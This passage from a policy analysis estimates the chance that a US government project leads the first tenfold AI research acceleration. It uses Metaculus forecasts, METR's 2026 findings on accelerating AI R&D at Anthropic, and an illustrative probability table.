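Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, think a government project is much less likely. The workshop's organizers cited the site's 2025 estimate of a 13 percent chance that a government would develop the first "transformative" AI. By July of that year, the forecast on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) had moved to 15 percent for a government and 76 percent for a for-profit company.

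A similar question about AGI, Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), stood at 10 percent for a government project in early 2025 and 11 percent in late October 2026. Between those dates, the Pentagon blacklisted one leading developer and the Commerce Department took two of that developer's models off the market. The forecast may have barely changed because many of the individual predictions are old, since the number of participants grew only from 94 to 97 in the last year. Forecasters may also have thought that neither event mattered much to who builds AGI. The question isn't limited to the United States, so part of the 11 percent presumably reflects the chance of a Chinese government project.

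Metaculus users expect some kind of large AGI program. In October 2025, the median answer to Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) was November 2027. A year later it was February 2028, close to the date Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness*. The site's median date for the first general AI was November 2030, so its users seem to expect a national program to start before AGI arrives but a company to build AGI anyway. Both could happen if the program mostly pays companies or starts too late to catch up with them.

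There are almost no forecasts of outright nationalization. In June 2026, Metaculus listed a question about the nationalization of AI companies before 2030, but only three people had answered it.

At the other extreme, *Will the USG centralize frontier AI development in a single government project?*, a play-money market, stood at 57 percent in December 2025. Its conditions are stricter than the workshop's. The government must provide most of the funding and have full executive control, and no private American company may compete with the project. But the government also has longer to meet them, until the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 25 percent, which could come well after AIR-10. Only a handful of people had traded, so one bet could have moved the price a long way.

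### The milestone may fall within the present term

None of these forecasts accounts for the findings that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published on November 5, 2026. METR had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

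The estimate is rough. METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could support a less dramatic account, in which progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but thinks the results from Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

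Doubling the pace of progress is still some way short of AIR-10. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what METR's finding implies for researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

- Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
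- Better algorithms take both researchers' labor and computers for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the gain in labor must be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times.
- Researchers find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labor each month. Cotra's guess for the current gain is about ten times.

A tenfold gain in labor does not amount to AIR-10, because the workshop defines AIR-10 by research progress, which Cotra estimates is only two to three times faster. By the same squaring rule, tenfold progress would take about a hundredfold gain in labor, and more as ideas get harder to find. Anthropic is therefore probably not close to AIR-10 yet, unless its gains keep compounding.

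*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The forecasters, writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, all now think this will likely happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

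METR's report was the biggest single reason they changed their forecast, so it does not independently confirm METR's forecast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer. This makes the new evidence striking, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the model, and they say they have not worked out where it went wrong. Still, their milestone is demanding enough that if they are even roughly right, AIR-10 will probably arrive before January 2029.

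An early AIR-10 leaves less time for a state project. Four workshop participants had raised this, arguing that a slow-moving government might not have a plan ready. A new government laboratory now looks especially unlikely. A contract could be much quicker, because a willing company could agree within weeks to give the government both powers that the workshop's definition requires.

Faster progress also makes it more likely that something will frighten officials into acting. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI researcher of this kind, and perhaps the model itself. Five workshop participants thought a military rival's breakthrough would make legal compulsion more likely. But the government can lead the first AIR-10 only if the shock comes before the model is finished, and officials may not know how close that is. In its *Review of the "Risks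 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. If a company and an evaluator with months of access can't be sure when a model crosses a threshold, officials with less access will probably find out late. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might give officials more warning.

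### An illustrative update

The table below shows one way to combine these effects, using assumptions invented for illustration, not estimates from the workshop. The numbers in the 2025 column happen to reproduce the group's 34 percent. As in the workshop, all figures are conditional on AIR-10 arriving in the United States by 2035.

| Assumption | 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIR-10 arrives before the term ends in January 2029 | 40% | 75% |
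| If so, a security shock comes early enough to matter | 20% | 30% |
| Government leads, if AIR-10 arrives this term after a shock | 50% | 50% |
| Government leads, if AIR-10 arrives this term without a shock | 10% | 10% |
| Government leads, if AIR-10 arrives later | 45% | 45% |
| **Result: government leads at any time by 2035** | **34%** | **28%** |
| **Result: government leads before January 2029** | **7%** | **17%** |

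For December 2026, the chance that the government leads if AIR-10 arrives this term is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 0.45 ≈ 0.28.

The 75 percent is a compromise between the AI Futures Project's dates and the later ones on Metaculus. With the new timing but no greater risk of a shock, the result would be 25 percent. For it to return to 34 percent, the chance of a timely shock would have to rise to about 50 percent. If quick contracts raised the chance of the government taking charge in calm conditions from 10 to 20 percent, the result would be 33 percent. All of these changes are small compared with the participants' average range of 11 to 61 percent.

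The last row matters more for the present administration. Earlier arrival makes a government-led AIR-10 less likely overall but more likely under President Trump, because AIR-10 is then more likely to arrive during his term. This holds even if the risk of a shock stays at 20 percent, in which case the chance would be 13.5 percent. The increase would disappear only if the government had less than a 10 percent chance of leading when AIR-10 arrives this term. An estimate that low is defensible, since Congress did not fund the Pentagon's computing program and the White House says it would rather work with companies than regulate them.

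The workshop's 46 percent figure for military or intelligence control would put the chance of a military-led AIR-10 before January 2029 at about 8 percent, up from 3 percent under the 2025 assumptions. A security shock might raise the military's share, since the project would then exist mainly for defense. But one participant expected a hurried project to bypass the normal chain of command, which could leave the White House in charge instead of the Pentagon.
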